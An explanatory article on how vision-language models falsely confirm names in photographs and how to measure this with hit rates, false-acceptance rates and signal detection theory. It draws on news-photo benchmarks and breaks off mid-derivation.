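# Do vision-language models confirm people, places and events that are not in a photograph?

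## What it means to check a name against a photograph

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on these models. People check photographs by uploading them to a chatbot, or by tagging the chatbot under a post, and asking whether the picture shows the person, place or event named in the caption. The model sometimes confirms a caption that is wrong.

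On 9 July 2018, the Geospatial Information Authority of Japan took an aerial photograph of the flooded town of Mabi, part of the city of Kurashiki. Ni (2026), in *SAFE-MR*, put a false caption under it: "This photo shows the 2025 flood in City A." Ni made up the mismatch as an illustration, but real posts also mislabel flood pictures. In July 2025, a Facebook user posted a still from a video of floods in southern Brazil as a view of Bulacan, a province of the Philippines. The post had drawn 142,000 reactions and 35,000 shares by the time of VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025).

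Suppose someone gives a model the Mabi picture and asks whether it shows City A. The picture shows a flooded town, so everything visible fits the caption, and only the name and the year are wrong. A good answer would be no, or at least that the picture alone isn't enough to identify the city.

### From pixels to a yes or a no

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. It also lets the patches influence one another, so each list contains some local detail and some information about the overall scene (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The projector, a small network, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted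 lists together with the question, as if they were words too.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 patches, in a grid of 64 by 64, each 14 pixels wide. It then averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which can contain all of a distant street sign or a face in a crowd.

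The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it picks the most probable next token given the image, the question and the text it has written so far, as *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Unless the chatbot adds a search tool, the model does not look the photograph up in an archive or compare it with a stored picture of City A. It has only the image patches, the wording of the question and what it learned in training.

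Researchers can get a clear yes or no from a model by comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, put every spelling of yes in the model's vocabulary ("Yes", "yes", "YES") into one group and every spelling of no into another. They add up the scores within each group, convert the two totals into probabilities that sum to one, and take the larger. This prevents rambling answers, but a 51 to 49 split produces the same yes as a 99 to 1 split, and the calculation ignores any weight the model would have put on "I can't tell".

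### The task and its neighbours

The same paper formally defines the task, entity verification, as deciding whether each named entity *e* in a set *E* of persons, places and events from a news article is visible in the accompanying photograph *I*. A named entity is a particular thing with a proper name, such as Kurashiki, rather than a general description like "a town". For news photographs the right answer is usually no, because articles mention far more entities than a photograph can show. In one English-language collection that Tahmasebi and colleagues annotated, the articles contained 5,860 persons, places and events, of which the annotator confirmed 293 (5%) in the photographs.

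In open naming, the question contains no name, and the model has to find one among everything it knows. In verification, the user supplies a name, which may be wrong, and the model has to judge it. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds both tasks from the same street photographs. The model either has to say where a photograph was taken, or is given a claimed location and has to say whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of it. The project grew out of a failure of open naming, when one of the two researchers photographed a building while travelling, asked a model what it was, and got the name of a more famous building a few hundred metres away.

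Much of the older research on false yeses concerns kinds of object. Tests such as CHAIR (2018) and POPE (2023) measure whether models report objects, such as a dog or a bench, that are not in the picture. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using questions that replace the entity in the picture with a related but absent one. Swapping in a proper name changes what the model needs to know. Anyone who knows what bridges look like can tell whether a picture shows a bridge, but recognizing London Bridge requires knowledge of that particular bridge.

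Entity verification also differs from detecting AI-generated images. In *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, Nicholas reported for the Australian news agency AAP that Facebook users shared both AI-generated images and genuine clips of floods in other countries after deadly floods in Nepal in August 2026. A perfect detector of AI images would have flagged the AI-generated images but none of the foreign clips. A chatbot can make both kinds of error about the same event. When a building burned down near Glasgow Central Station, someone posted genuine footage on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. xAI's chatbot, Grok, told users that the footage showed Tel Aviv and insisted that a real photograph of the same fire was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

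### Absent, similar or impossible to tell

A model makes the most obvious kind of wrong confirmation when it says yes to something that is not in the photograph. Suppose an article about a trade dispute names a minister, the photograph shows a container port, and the model confirms that the minister is pictured. Nothing in the photograph suggests that person, so the name can only have come from the question.

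When a wrong name belongs to a lookalike, something in the photograph does resemble the named person, place or event. In August 2025 Grok identified a girl in a news photograph as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old from Yemen, and dated the picture to 2018. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the girl was Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, photographed in Gaza City that same month, and that a French member of parliament who had posted the picture faced accusations of spreading disinformation. In a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, usually Francis. Users in both cases had asked open questions. A question containing the wrong name would have added a suggestion to the resemblance.

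Researchers test models by deliberately putting a wrong name, or decoy, in the question. A good decoy is similar to the correct answer. For example, Tahmasebi and colleagues include sets that replace a person with someone of the same country and gender, or a place with another 25 to 200 kilometres away.

Some photographs do not show enough to confirm or rule out a name. The Mabi picture with its false caption is one of these, and Ni labels it as showing flooding, with the place and date unverified. When Zhang and Wang screened street photographs, a vision model accepted 65 images that their human reviewer then rejected because nothing in the frame identified a location. The model's checklist did not include that criterion, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a blank wall scored well on every item.

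For a photograph like that, the right answer is "cannot tell", and a yes is unjustified even when it happens to be true. This makes the error hard to count, because whether the camera captured the named entity or only something resembling it is a separate question from whether the photograph contains enough evidence to tell. An unjustified yes looks like a success if the flood was in City A, but is a false acceptance (a yes to a named entity that is not in the photograph) if it was somewhere else. A test that checks only whether the yes or no is correct cannot distinguish a model that recognised the city from one that guessed.

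Ni separates two judgments, whether the claim is true and whether the available evidence is enough to decide, and lets the system abstain. A system can refute the caption once the Japanese agency's record of the picture turns up, though neither the picture nor the truth of the claim has changed. People do not always agree on when evidence is enough. A second annotator reviewed 600 of Ni's evidence packets without seeing the first annotator's answers, and the two agreed on 82%.

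Checking a name against a photograph also depends on what the viewer recognises. The Brazilian video behind the Bulacan post shows the Arena do Grêmio, a football stadium in Porto Alegre. A viewer who recognises the stadium can reject the Philippine caption on sight, but other viewers have only rooftops and water to judge by.

### Persons, places and events

Except for identical twins, each person's face is distinct. Anyone who knows the face can check the name from one clear view. Others can compare the face directly with a reference photograph (a picture known to show the named person).

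A city can be photographed from many places, and a reference photograph will match few of those views. Tahmasebi and colleagues had this problem when they gave models pictures from the web for comparison. A web image of Hannover may show a different landmark from the one in the news photograph. The name can also mean a German city or an American one, and an image search for Liverpool returns the football club. A mismatch between two faces is good evidence that they belong to different people, but two street scenes can look different even when they are a few minutes' walk apart.

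The same photograph can also show a street, a city, a country and a continent, so whether a yes is wrong depends on how specific a place the question names. This is why Zhang and Wang had to set a distance. Identifying a place often means weighing many small clues. In the Tow Center's test, the chatbot Perplexity used a Spanish-looking number plate, the style of the buildings and the colour of the water to place a flood photograph in Valencia. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and put the flood in Venice, Italy.

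Often only the date distinguishes one event from another. On 8 March 2024 Antara Foto, part of Indonesia's state news agency, took a drone photograph of a flooded neighbourhood in Padang, on the island of Sumatra. In late 2025 news outlets in several countries ran it as a picture of new floods, as Munmun documented for the fact-checking site Dismislab in *Mainstream media shares old photo as scenes of recent flood in Indonesia*. One outlet said it showed a flood in Papua, which was wrong about both the place and the event. Others said it showed the floods on Sumatra that November and December. The correct answer to "Does this show Sumatra?" is yes and to "Does this show the Sumatra floods of 2025?" is no, but nothing in the picture shows that it was taken twenty months earlier. Bohacek (2025), testing six language models on news images, likewise found the date harder to check than the location.

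### Visible, or merely consistent

The wording of the question also matters. Tahmasebi and colleagues tried several forms, including "Is the location of London Bridge shown in the image?" and one about whether the content of the image is consistent with the named entity. They scored all the forms against the same list of correct answers, but a yes to the first means that the picture establishes the location, while a yes to the second means only that nothing in the picture rules the entity out. The Mabi photograph is consistent with City A, and with any other town of similar build that has flooded. A model that answers yes to the consistency question is therefore correct, but it would be a mistake to take that answer as confirmation that the photograph shows City A.

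Zhang and Wang ask where the camera stood, which is a separate question from what the photograph shows. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower taken from two kilometres away shows the tower, but would fail a test that requires the camera to be within 150 metres of it. A photograph taken inside a Berlin hotel room may show nothing of the city.

Fact-checkers constantly face the difference between what a photograph shows and what is merely consistent with it, because they deal with out-of-context photographs, which are unaltered but presented with a false account of who, where or what they show. Bohacek calls out-of-context and misattributed imagery the leading form of media manipulation, and criticises existing detection methods for often checking only whether the scene fits the story. *UNMATCH* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false pairing can share its topic, objects and scene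 with a true one and differ in a single name, place or time. People who reuse a photograph pick one that fits the story, so a consistency check will pass the false pairings that fact-checkers most need to catch. Entity verification checks the names one at a time, so it can at least identify which part of the caption is wrong, which a verdict on the whole pairing cannot do.

Fact-checkers exposed the Padang and Bulacan photographs with evidence from outside the frame. In both cases they ran a reverse image search, which reduces a picture's colours, shapes and textures to a digital fingerprint and looks for matches in a database. The chatbots that the Tow Center tested in 2025 mostly described the picture in words and searched for those words instead, though GPT-5 was an occasional exception. That method only checks whether the description is consistent with something on the web. One chatbot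 mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Reverse image search can fail too, as CJR notes. It finds nothing when a picture has no earlier copy online, as with a bystander's upload during a breaking event, and the fact-checker then has to work from visual clues alone.

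## How false confirmation is measured

Two vision-language models can have the same accuracy even if one confirms many more false claims than the other. Suppose a researcher gives both models 100 true claims and 100 false ones, each a photograph paired with a name, and they have to answer yes or no. Model A accepts 90 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones. Model B accepts 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. Model A accepts most claims whether true or false, while Model B rejects most of them, but both answer 130 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 65%.

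The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a model accepts, which is 0.9 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts, 0.6 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. Three common measures combine H and F, two of them using p, the share of claims in the test that are true:

- Yes rate = pH + (1 − p)F
- Accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)
- Balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

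### Accuracy changes with the mix of claims

Suppose instead that only 5% of the names belong to something in the photograph, as in the English-language news collection that Tahmasebi and colleagues annotated. Out of 1,000 names, 50 would be present and 950 absent. At the same rates as before, Model A would accept 45 of the 50 present names and reject 380 of the 950 absent ones, for an accuracy of 42.5%. Model B would accept 20 and reject 855, for 87.5%. A program that always answered no would score 95%.

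The advantage reverses when most names are present. With 80% present, Model A scores 80% and Model B 50%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) warns of the same effect in a vision-language model that assesses damaged buildings. If a test contains many dangerous buildings, a model can raise its accuracy by flagging more buildings as dangerous, even if it gets no better at telling safe from dangerous.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it gives true and false claims equal weight, however many there are of each. But both models score 65% on it, so it does not show that they fail in opposite ways.

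Tests of object recognition often rank models by F1, which combines H with precision, the share of a model's yes answers that are correct. The formula is 2 × precision × H / (precision + H). On the original 200 claims, Model A gets 0.72 and Model B gets 0.53. A program that always answered yes would get 0.67, more than Model B. F1 is a poor choice for a study of false confirmation because it does not count correct rejections.

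### Separating recognition from leaning

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a model tells true claims from false ones and how readily it answers yes. Psychologists developed it for decisions based on imperfect evidence. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of deciding whether one has seen a face before. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory can be used in any area of psychology where people must distinguish two types of stimuli.

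Signal detection theory treats each pairing of a photograph and a name as giving the model some amount of evidence for a match. The model answers yes when the evidence passes a threshold. True names usually produce more evidence than false ones, but a good lookalike can produce more than a blurred shot of the right person. The evidence for true names and the evidence for false names therefore form two overlapping bell curves when plotted. Sensitivity, or d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres (*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026)).

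Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to estimate both numbers. H is the part of the true-name curve above the threshold, and F is the part of the false-name curve above it. A function called z converts these shares into distances, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). Half of a bell curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Percentage points count for more near the extremes: going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1. The formulas are:

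d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For Model A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25. For Model B, z(0.4) is −0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| False-acceptance rate F | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Yes rate, half the names present | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy, half the names present | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy, 5% of the names present | 42.5% | 87.5% |
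| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Criterion c | −0.77 | +0.77 |

The two models are equally good at telling true from false. They differ only in their threshold, with Model A leaning towards yes and Model B towards no. A d' of 0 means a model accepts true and false claims equally often. For a model that leans neither way, a d' of 1 gives 69% correct answers and a d' of 2 gives 84%.

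Model A's leaning towards yes accounts for about half of its false acceptances. With the same d' of 1.03 but a c of 0, it would accept about 30 of the 100 false claims instead of 60, and only about 70 of the true ones instead of 90. To get below 30 false acceptances without losing more hits, it would have to get better at telling true claims from false ones.

Some papers report the leaning as β instead of c, with β = exp((z(F)² − z(H)²) / 2). A β below 1 means the model leans towards yes. Model A has a β of 0.45, and Model B has a β of 2.2.

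The function z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so d' can't be calculated for a model that accepts every true claim. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the number of claims, separately for true and false claims. Accepting 100 out of 100 then counts as 100.5 / 101, or 0.995. With this correction, the highest possible d' depends on the size of the test. A perfect model gets about 5.2 with 100 claims of each kind and about 3.4 with 10 of each.

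The correction does not fix a test whose true claims are too easy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), language models had to distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs they had received. The hit rate was at its ceiling throughout, so d' and c both depended on F alone. A model with few false alarms appeared highly sensitive, but it might only have had a stricter threshold. A test of named entities would have the same weakness if all its true claims were about very famous faces.

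### Asking about each photograph twice

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each image with two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. For celebrities, the image has a red box around a person, and each question is whether the actor in the box has a particular name. The paper reports accuracy, the share of questions a model got right, and "accuracy+", the share of images for which it got both questions right. Random guessing gives 50% on accuracy and 25% on accuracy+.

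A model that always answers yes scores 50% on accuracy but 0 on accuracy+. VisualGLM-6B, a 2023 model, scored 51% on accuracy and 2% on accuracy+ for the celebrity questions, as a model would if it gave the same answer to both questions about nearly every image. The scores do not show whether that answer was yes or no. Pairing also ensures that the photographs are equally clear for true and false claims, because both claims in a pair are about the same photograph.

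Joint credit penalises models that lean towards either answer. If errors on the two questions were independent, Models A and B would each get 36% of pairs right, while a model with the same d' and no leaning would get 48%. Paired scoring is therefore stricter than accuracy but, like accuracy, does not distinguish Model A from Model B.

Li and colleagues also pair true and false questions in KnowHal, but score the two kinds separately. Their "hallucination proneness score" is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on misleading questions to accuracy on ordinary ones. Many of their questions ask for more than a yes or no, but in the yes-or-no example above, Model A would score 56% and Model B −125%, although their d' is equal. The score therefore mixes recognition with leaning, and Li and colleagues advise reading it alongside the two accuracies.

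When a test asks about two names for each photograph, a model could still accept the more famous name each time without using the photograph. NaturalBench, a test used in *VaPR* (2025), prevents this by pairing images as well as questions, so that the correct answer to the same question is yes for one image and no for the other. On it, LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards yes, and versions with the paper's additional training leaned towards no. *VaPR* attributes the change to better perception and reasoning, but the counts of yes and no answers would look the same if the training had only raised the threshold for answering yes.

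Zhang and Wang test for the shortcut by repeating their location claims with a street photograph from another continent, and again with a plain grey image. Before running the experiment, they decided to declare it invalid if the models accepted more than 20% of claims about the swapped photographs, or if F for the grey image came within five percentage points of F in the main test.

### Choosing the wrong names

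POPE, the object test from 2023, shows how much the choice of decoys matters, because its three versions use the same images and the same true claims. One version picks absent objects at random, another picks common objects, and the "adversarial" version picks objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, list the results of 17 models on 1,500 true and 1,500 false claims per version. InternVL2.5-26B accepted 1,402 of the true claims each time. Its other results, with d' and c calculated from the published counts, were:

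| Decoys | False claims accepted | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 4% | 3.26 | +0.12 |
| Common objects | 229 | 15% | 2.54 | −0.24 |
| Objects that co-occur | 361 | 24% | 2.22 | −0.40 |

The model's threshold probably stayed the same, because its hit rate did, even though c seems to show a shift from a slight leaning towards no to a clear leaning towards yes. Harder decoys produce more evidence for a match, which moves the false-name curve and therefore the midpoint from which c is measured. Researchers can compare c between models tested on the same decoys, but a change in c between easy and hard decoys does not prove that a model has become readier to say yes.

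Very hard decoys can push d' below zero. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether two photographs showed the same animal, a task much like comparing a face with a reference photograph. On Grevy's zebras, the average d' was 1.35 when different animals looked nothing alike and 0.39 when the researchers paired photographs without regard to appearance. The hardest condition used different animals that looked very similar and photographs of the same animal that looked very different. In that condition, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d' across the species tested, meaning that they answered yes more often for different animals than for the same one. Models that judge by general resemblance will produce this result, whereas guessing would keep d' near zero.

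Zhang and Wang vary difficulty by choosing decoys between 150 metres and 6 kilometres from the true place. They calculate d' for each band of distances and report the nearest band in which it reaches 1, which they call the discrimination radius. Where possible, they choose decoys that people name about as often as the true place when saying where they are. Otherwise a model could reject a famous museum just because the photograph shows no museum, even if it could not recognise the location.

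### "Cannot tell" and refusals

A forced yes-or-no test has no correct option when a photograph doesn't contain enough evidence. The model has to guess, and its bias toward yes or no determines the answer. In their open-naming task, Zhang and Wang found that models declined to name a building in 43.6% of answers when the instructions allowed them to decline, and in 1.6% when they did not. Allowing models to decline could have a larger or smaller effect on yes-or-no questions, but a forced test may well overstate how often a chatbot would confirm a name when free to decline.

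When a model can answer "cannot tell", its score depends on how the researcher counts that answer. Suppose a model faces 100 false claims, accepts 20, rejects 40 and declines to answer 40. If declining counts as a no, F is 20%. If the researcher drops the declined answers, F is 20 out of 60, or 33%. If declining counts as an error, the error rate is 60%. Dropping declined answers also makes the test easier, because models tend to decline the hard cases. Zhang and Wang chose not to filter their naming results for this reason. One solution is to report the third answer separately, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did when people judged whether their teammates were human or AI and could answer "not sure". Reporting the shares of false claims accepted, rejected and declined lets readers calculate any of these rates.

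Refusals can badly distort a ranking. GPT-4V scored 0% on MME's celebrity questions, on both accuracy and accuracy+, though it was the best of 30 models at recognising film posters. Random guessing would get about half of the 340 celebrity questions right. Most likely, GPT-4V declined to identify people and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. If so, its score doesn't show whether it would have confirmed a false name.

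### Wording the question and reading the answer

Tahmasebi and colleagues found that wording greatly affected the accuracy of BLIP-2, another 2023 model. Its accuracy on persons was 33% when they asked whether the named person was shown and added "Answer with yes or no", and 78% when they asked whether any person in the image was consistent with the name. The same change reduced its accuracy on events from 63% to 20%. It is impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether a wording improved recognition or only made the model answer "no" more often, which would also raise accuracy wherever most of the named people or events are absent from the images.

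Evidence from text-only models suggests that prompts can move the threshold a lot. *Represented but misread* (2026) told language models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and had them judge whether each one was. The higher figure moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left d' roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure they saw. A value of c therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and may be different for a chatbot with other instructions.

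Researchers sometimes check for yes-bias by reversing the question, for example by asking whether the photograph shows somewhere other than City A. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that one reversal isn't enough, because a yes combines a verdict on the claim, a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for whichever option the prompt lists first. A changed answer could come from any of the three, so a test has to vary the claim, the answer words and their order independently.

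Researchers who read the answer from token probabilities rather than from the text can move the cut-off away from 50% and see how H and F change, or they can compare the probability of yes for two names. Tahmasebi and colleagues compare two names in one experiment, counting an answer as correct when the true name gets a higher probability than the false one. A bias toward yes or no cancels out if it affects both names equally. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, Models A and B would both score about 77% on this comparison, against 65% on separate questions. The comparison measures recognition well, but a user who uploads one caption supplies only one name. Token probabilities also aren't always available for commercial models, so Zhang and Wang ask the model for a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1.

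A person or a program has to interpret free-text answers. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to judge answers to their misleading questions. They checked 100 of its judgments on entity questions by hand and agreed with 92. They caution against reading much into small differences between models.

### When the answer key is wrong

Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all 500 POPE images. Of the claims that POPE listed as true, 9.3% were false and 13.8% were ambiguous. Typical mistakes were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the claims listed as false, 1.7% were true and 4.3% were ambiguous.

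A yes to the "motorcycle" counts as a hit under the original key but as a false acceptance under the corrected one. On the version with random decoys, false acceptances nearly doubled for most models after the correction. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of the 17 models on average F1. *DASH* (2025) likewise found so many labelling errors among the remaining false positives that it describes POPE as saturated, meaning that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones.

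These errors are about everyday objects, which anyone can check by looking at the photograph. Proper names are probably harder to label, since the annotator has to know the person or place. Tahmasebi and colleagues had their news collections checked by one annotator, who was allowed to search the web.

### What a test has to report

To tell poor recognition from yes-bias, a reader needs both H and F for the same model and prompt. A test with only false claims measures only F. An F of 0.6 could come from a model that accepts 60% of all names at random, with a d' of 0, or from one that accepts 99% of true names, with a d' of about 2.1 and a very low threshold. If a paper reports only accuracy and the yes rate, and half of its claims are true, readers can calculate H as accuracy plus yes rate minus 0.5, and F as yes rate minus accuracy plus 0.5.

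The precision of d' also depends on the number of claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the 95% margin of error on Model A's d' of 1.03 is about ±0.4. Several photographs of one street or one politician add less information than the same number of unrelated photographs, because a model tends to make the same mistake on every photograph of the same subject. Zhang and Wang allow for this by treating each site, rather than each answer, as the independent unit.

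A negative c does not establish yes-bias, even when it is calculated from both H and F, because lookalike decoys can also produce one. The test also needs photographs that look nothing like the named subject, such as Zhang and Wang's pictures from another continent, because a model that still answers yes to those is basing its answer on the question.

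## Tests on news photographs and the names in their articles

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested five vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 on entity verification, using photographs from real news articles. They reported each model's accuracy but not its hit rate or its false-acceptance rate, which is how often it confirmed an absent name. Readers have to calculate the false-acceptance rate from other numbers in the paper, and the result depends on which names the researchers scored.

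### From an article to a list of questions

The procedure starts with two programs, spaCy and Wikifier, which find the persons, locations and events in the article's text and link each one to an entry in a knowledge base. This step can introduce errors before any model processes the photograph. Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues built the older system that the 2025 study extends. In *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency* (2020), they reported that little-known persons were sometimes confused with others of a similar name.

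The researchers then turn each name into a separate question. The model receives the photograph and the question but not the article, so it has no context for working out which Hannover the reporter meant. The researchers add up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" and of all spellings of "no", and take the one with the higher total as the model's answer.

The five models were BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Mantis and DeepSeek-VL. None had more than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the researchers ran them in compressed form on two graphics cards. They dropped BLIP-2 after comparing question wordings, because up to 11% of its answers were unusable.

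### The photographs and the count of names

The English-language collection, TamperedNews-Ent, uses articles from 2014. News400-Ent uses articles that three German news websites published between August 2018 and January 2019. The data used to train models in 2023 may well include some of these photographs with their original captions, which would make the test easier than checking a photograph taken after training.

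| Collection | Type of name | Articles | Names listed | Visible in the photograph | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperedNews-Ent | Persons | 104 | 2,940 | 104 (4%) | 96% |
| TamperedNews-Ent | Locations | 100 | 2,419 | 123 (5%) | 95% |
| TamperedNews-Ent | Events | 98 | 501 | 66 (13%) | 87% |
| News400-Ent | Persons | 122 | 3,498 | 642 (18%) | 82% |
| News400-Ent | Locations | 67 | 3,276 | 926 (28%) | 72% |
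| News400-Ent | Events | 25 | 489 | 137 (28%) | 72% |

The English collection lists 28 persons per article, most likely because the list includes decoys. In the much larger set from which it comes, Müller-Budack and colleagues counted an average of four different persons in each article that named any. Each article comes with its true names and with tampered sets, four for persons and four for locations, in which other names replace the true ones. An average article has 4.9 locations, so the true set and four tampered sets would total 24.5, close to the 24.2 per article that the English collection lists. *News400 Dataset*, the German collection's page at TIB, the research library in Hannover where several of the researchers work, also describes the files as containing both "untampered and tampered entities".

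If the list does include decoys, an article's own names appear in its photograph more often than the table suggests, perhaps a quarter of the time for persons and locations, but they would still be absent in most cases. Three experts who checked the German articles for Müller-Budack and colleagues confirmed a named person in the photographs of 116 of the 322 articles that mentioned any, a named location in 69 of 389, and a named event in 31 of 170. It is therefore normal for a model to answer correctly that a named person, place or event is not in the photograph, even when nobody has misused the picture.

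The German counts are harder to explain because they imply more than five visible people and almost 14 locations per photograph. Fourteen is a lot even if a city and its country both count, so the shares for that collection deserve less weight.

The third collection, MMG-Ent, covers only locations and has 200 pairs, each a photograph and a location. The photographs already had labels for city, country and continent, and the researchers added false locations using the same swapping methods.

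### Four ways to ask

Tahmasebi and colleagues compared four question templates on the English collection, filling in the type and the name for each question. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5: persons | Locations | Events | InstructBLIP: persons | Locations | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is [type] [name] shown in the image? | 52% | 52% | 76% | 73% | 72% | 59% |
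| The same, plus "Answer with yes or no." | 68% | 64% | 70% | 65% | 64% | 83% |
| Is the content of the image consistent with the [type] [name]? | 29% | 44% | 78% | 60% | 60% | 87% |
| Is any [type] from the image consistent with [name]? | 51% | 47% | 67% | 70% | 67% | 63% |

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on persons ranged from 29% to 68% depending on the wording of the prompt, with the same photographs and names. Adding "Answer with yes or no" raised its accuracy on persons by 16 points but lowered InstructBLIP's by 8.

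Part of LLaVA-1.5's 29% may come from the question itself, since a photograph can be consistent with a person who is not visible in it. That does not explain why InstructBLIP scored 60% on the same question.

The paper's text contradicts its table of results, so one of them must be wrong. According to the text, both models did better on persons and events when asked what was shown, and better on locations when asked what was consistent. In the table, both models scored highest on locations when asked what was shown, and highest on events when asked what was consistent.

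The researchers chose each model's best wording on the English collection and used it in their later experiments, so some of the English results that follow could be slightly too high. Yet some later scores are higher than those in the wording test and others are lower. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 64% to 79% on locations and fell from 68% to 61% on persons, although neither test used reference photographs. One possible reason is that the researchers read the answers differently in the two tests. They counted unusable answers in the wording test, up to 22% for LLaVA-1.5 on events, and such answers cannot occur with a method that only compares the probabilities of yes and no. In that test, they may therefore have scored the text that the models wrote.

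### Giving the model something to compare

Without a reference photograph, a model has to rely on its training to recognize the named person or place. Tahmasebi and colleagues also gave the model up to 20 pictures per name for comparison, taken from Google, Bing and the knowledge base Wikidata.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 accept only one image at a time, so the researchers joined the news photograph and one reference photograph into a single image, side by side or one above the other, whichever was closer to a square. They marked the two halves with coloured borders so that the question could refer to each. Mantis and DeepSeek-VL accept several images, so they received the two photographs as a series. In both set-ups, the model answered once for each reference photograph, and the researchers used the majority answer or, in a tie, the answer with the higher average probability.

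The table shows accuracy without and then with reference photographs.

| Model | Persons, English | Persons, German | Locations, English | Locations, German | Events, English | Events, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 66% → 73% | 68% → 71% | 81% → 78% | 75% → 67% | 76% → 72% | 79% → 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61% → 78% | 63% → 77% | 79% → 73% | 70% → 70% | 71% → 77% | 57% → 85% |
| Mantis | 63% → 84% | 68% → 80% | 79% → 74% | 74% → 70% | 73% → 74% | 60% → 72% |
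| DeepSeek-VL | 66% → 80% | 65% → 78% | 79% → 62% | 75% → 61% | 70% → 72% | 61% → 80% |

Every model improved on persons, and Mantis gained 21 points on the English collection. A model that doesn't know the person can still compare faces. The vote also helps, since one bad reference photograph can't determine the answer. It would help more if the 20 comparisons were independent, but they all use the same news photograph. If the face in it is blurred or turned away, the model may make the same mistake 20 times.

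No model improved on locations. Tahmasebi and colleagues attribute this to reference photographs that show a different part of the city, or something else with the same name. A majority vote makes that problem worse. If a news photograph shows a square in Hannover and only five of the 20 reference photographs show that square, a model that judged every pair of pictures correctly would vote 15 to 5 against the correct name.

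Müller-Budack and colleagues had avoided this in their older system by using only the best-matching reference photograph for a location. In their tests, this worked better than stricter rules that required several reference photographs to be similar. But with yes-or-no questions, a single misleading reference photograph can lead the system to confirm a false name.

For events, the German scores rose sharply, but they come from only 25 articles, and the English scores hardly changed. If each English score is based on about 100 names, as the paper suggests, its margin of error is around nine points either way. The gain for Mantis on persons is too large to be due to chance. Without reference photographs, the models scored between 61% and 66% on persons, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

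MMG-Ent had no reference photographs. The models got 60% to 74% of cities right but only 26% to 52% of countries, and on continents they ranged from 11% for Mantis to 76% for DeepSeek-VL. Guessing at random would get 50%, so Mantis was systematically wrong about continents. Accuracy does not show whether Mantis confirmed wrong continents or rejected right ones.

### How many absent names did the models confirm?

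The share of wrong answers, *e*, is made up of missed names and false acceptances. With *p* as the share of names that are visible,

e = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

The paper gives *e* for each model but not H. Since H has to lie between 0 and 1, F still has limits. It is lowest if the model missed every visible name, so that as many errors as possible were misses, and highest if the model missed none:

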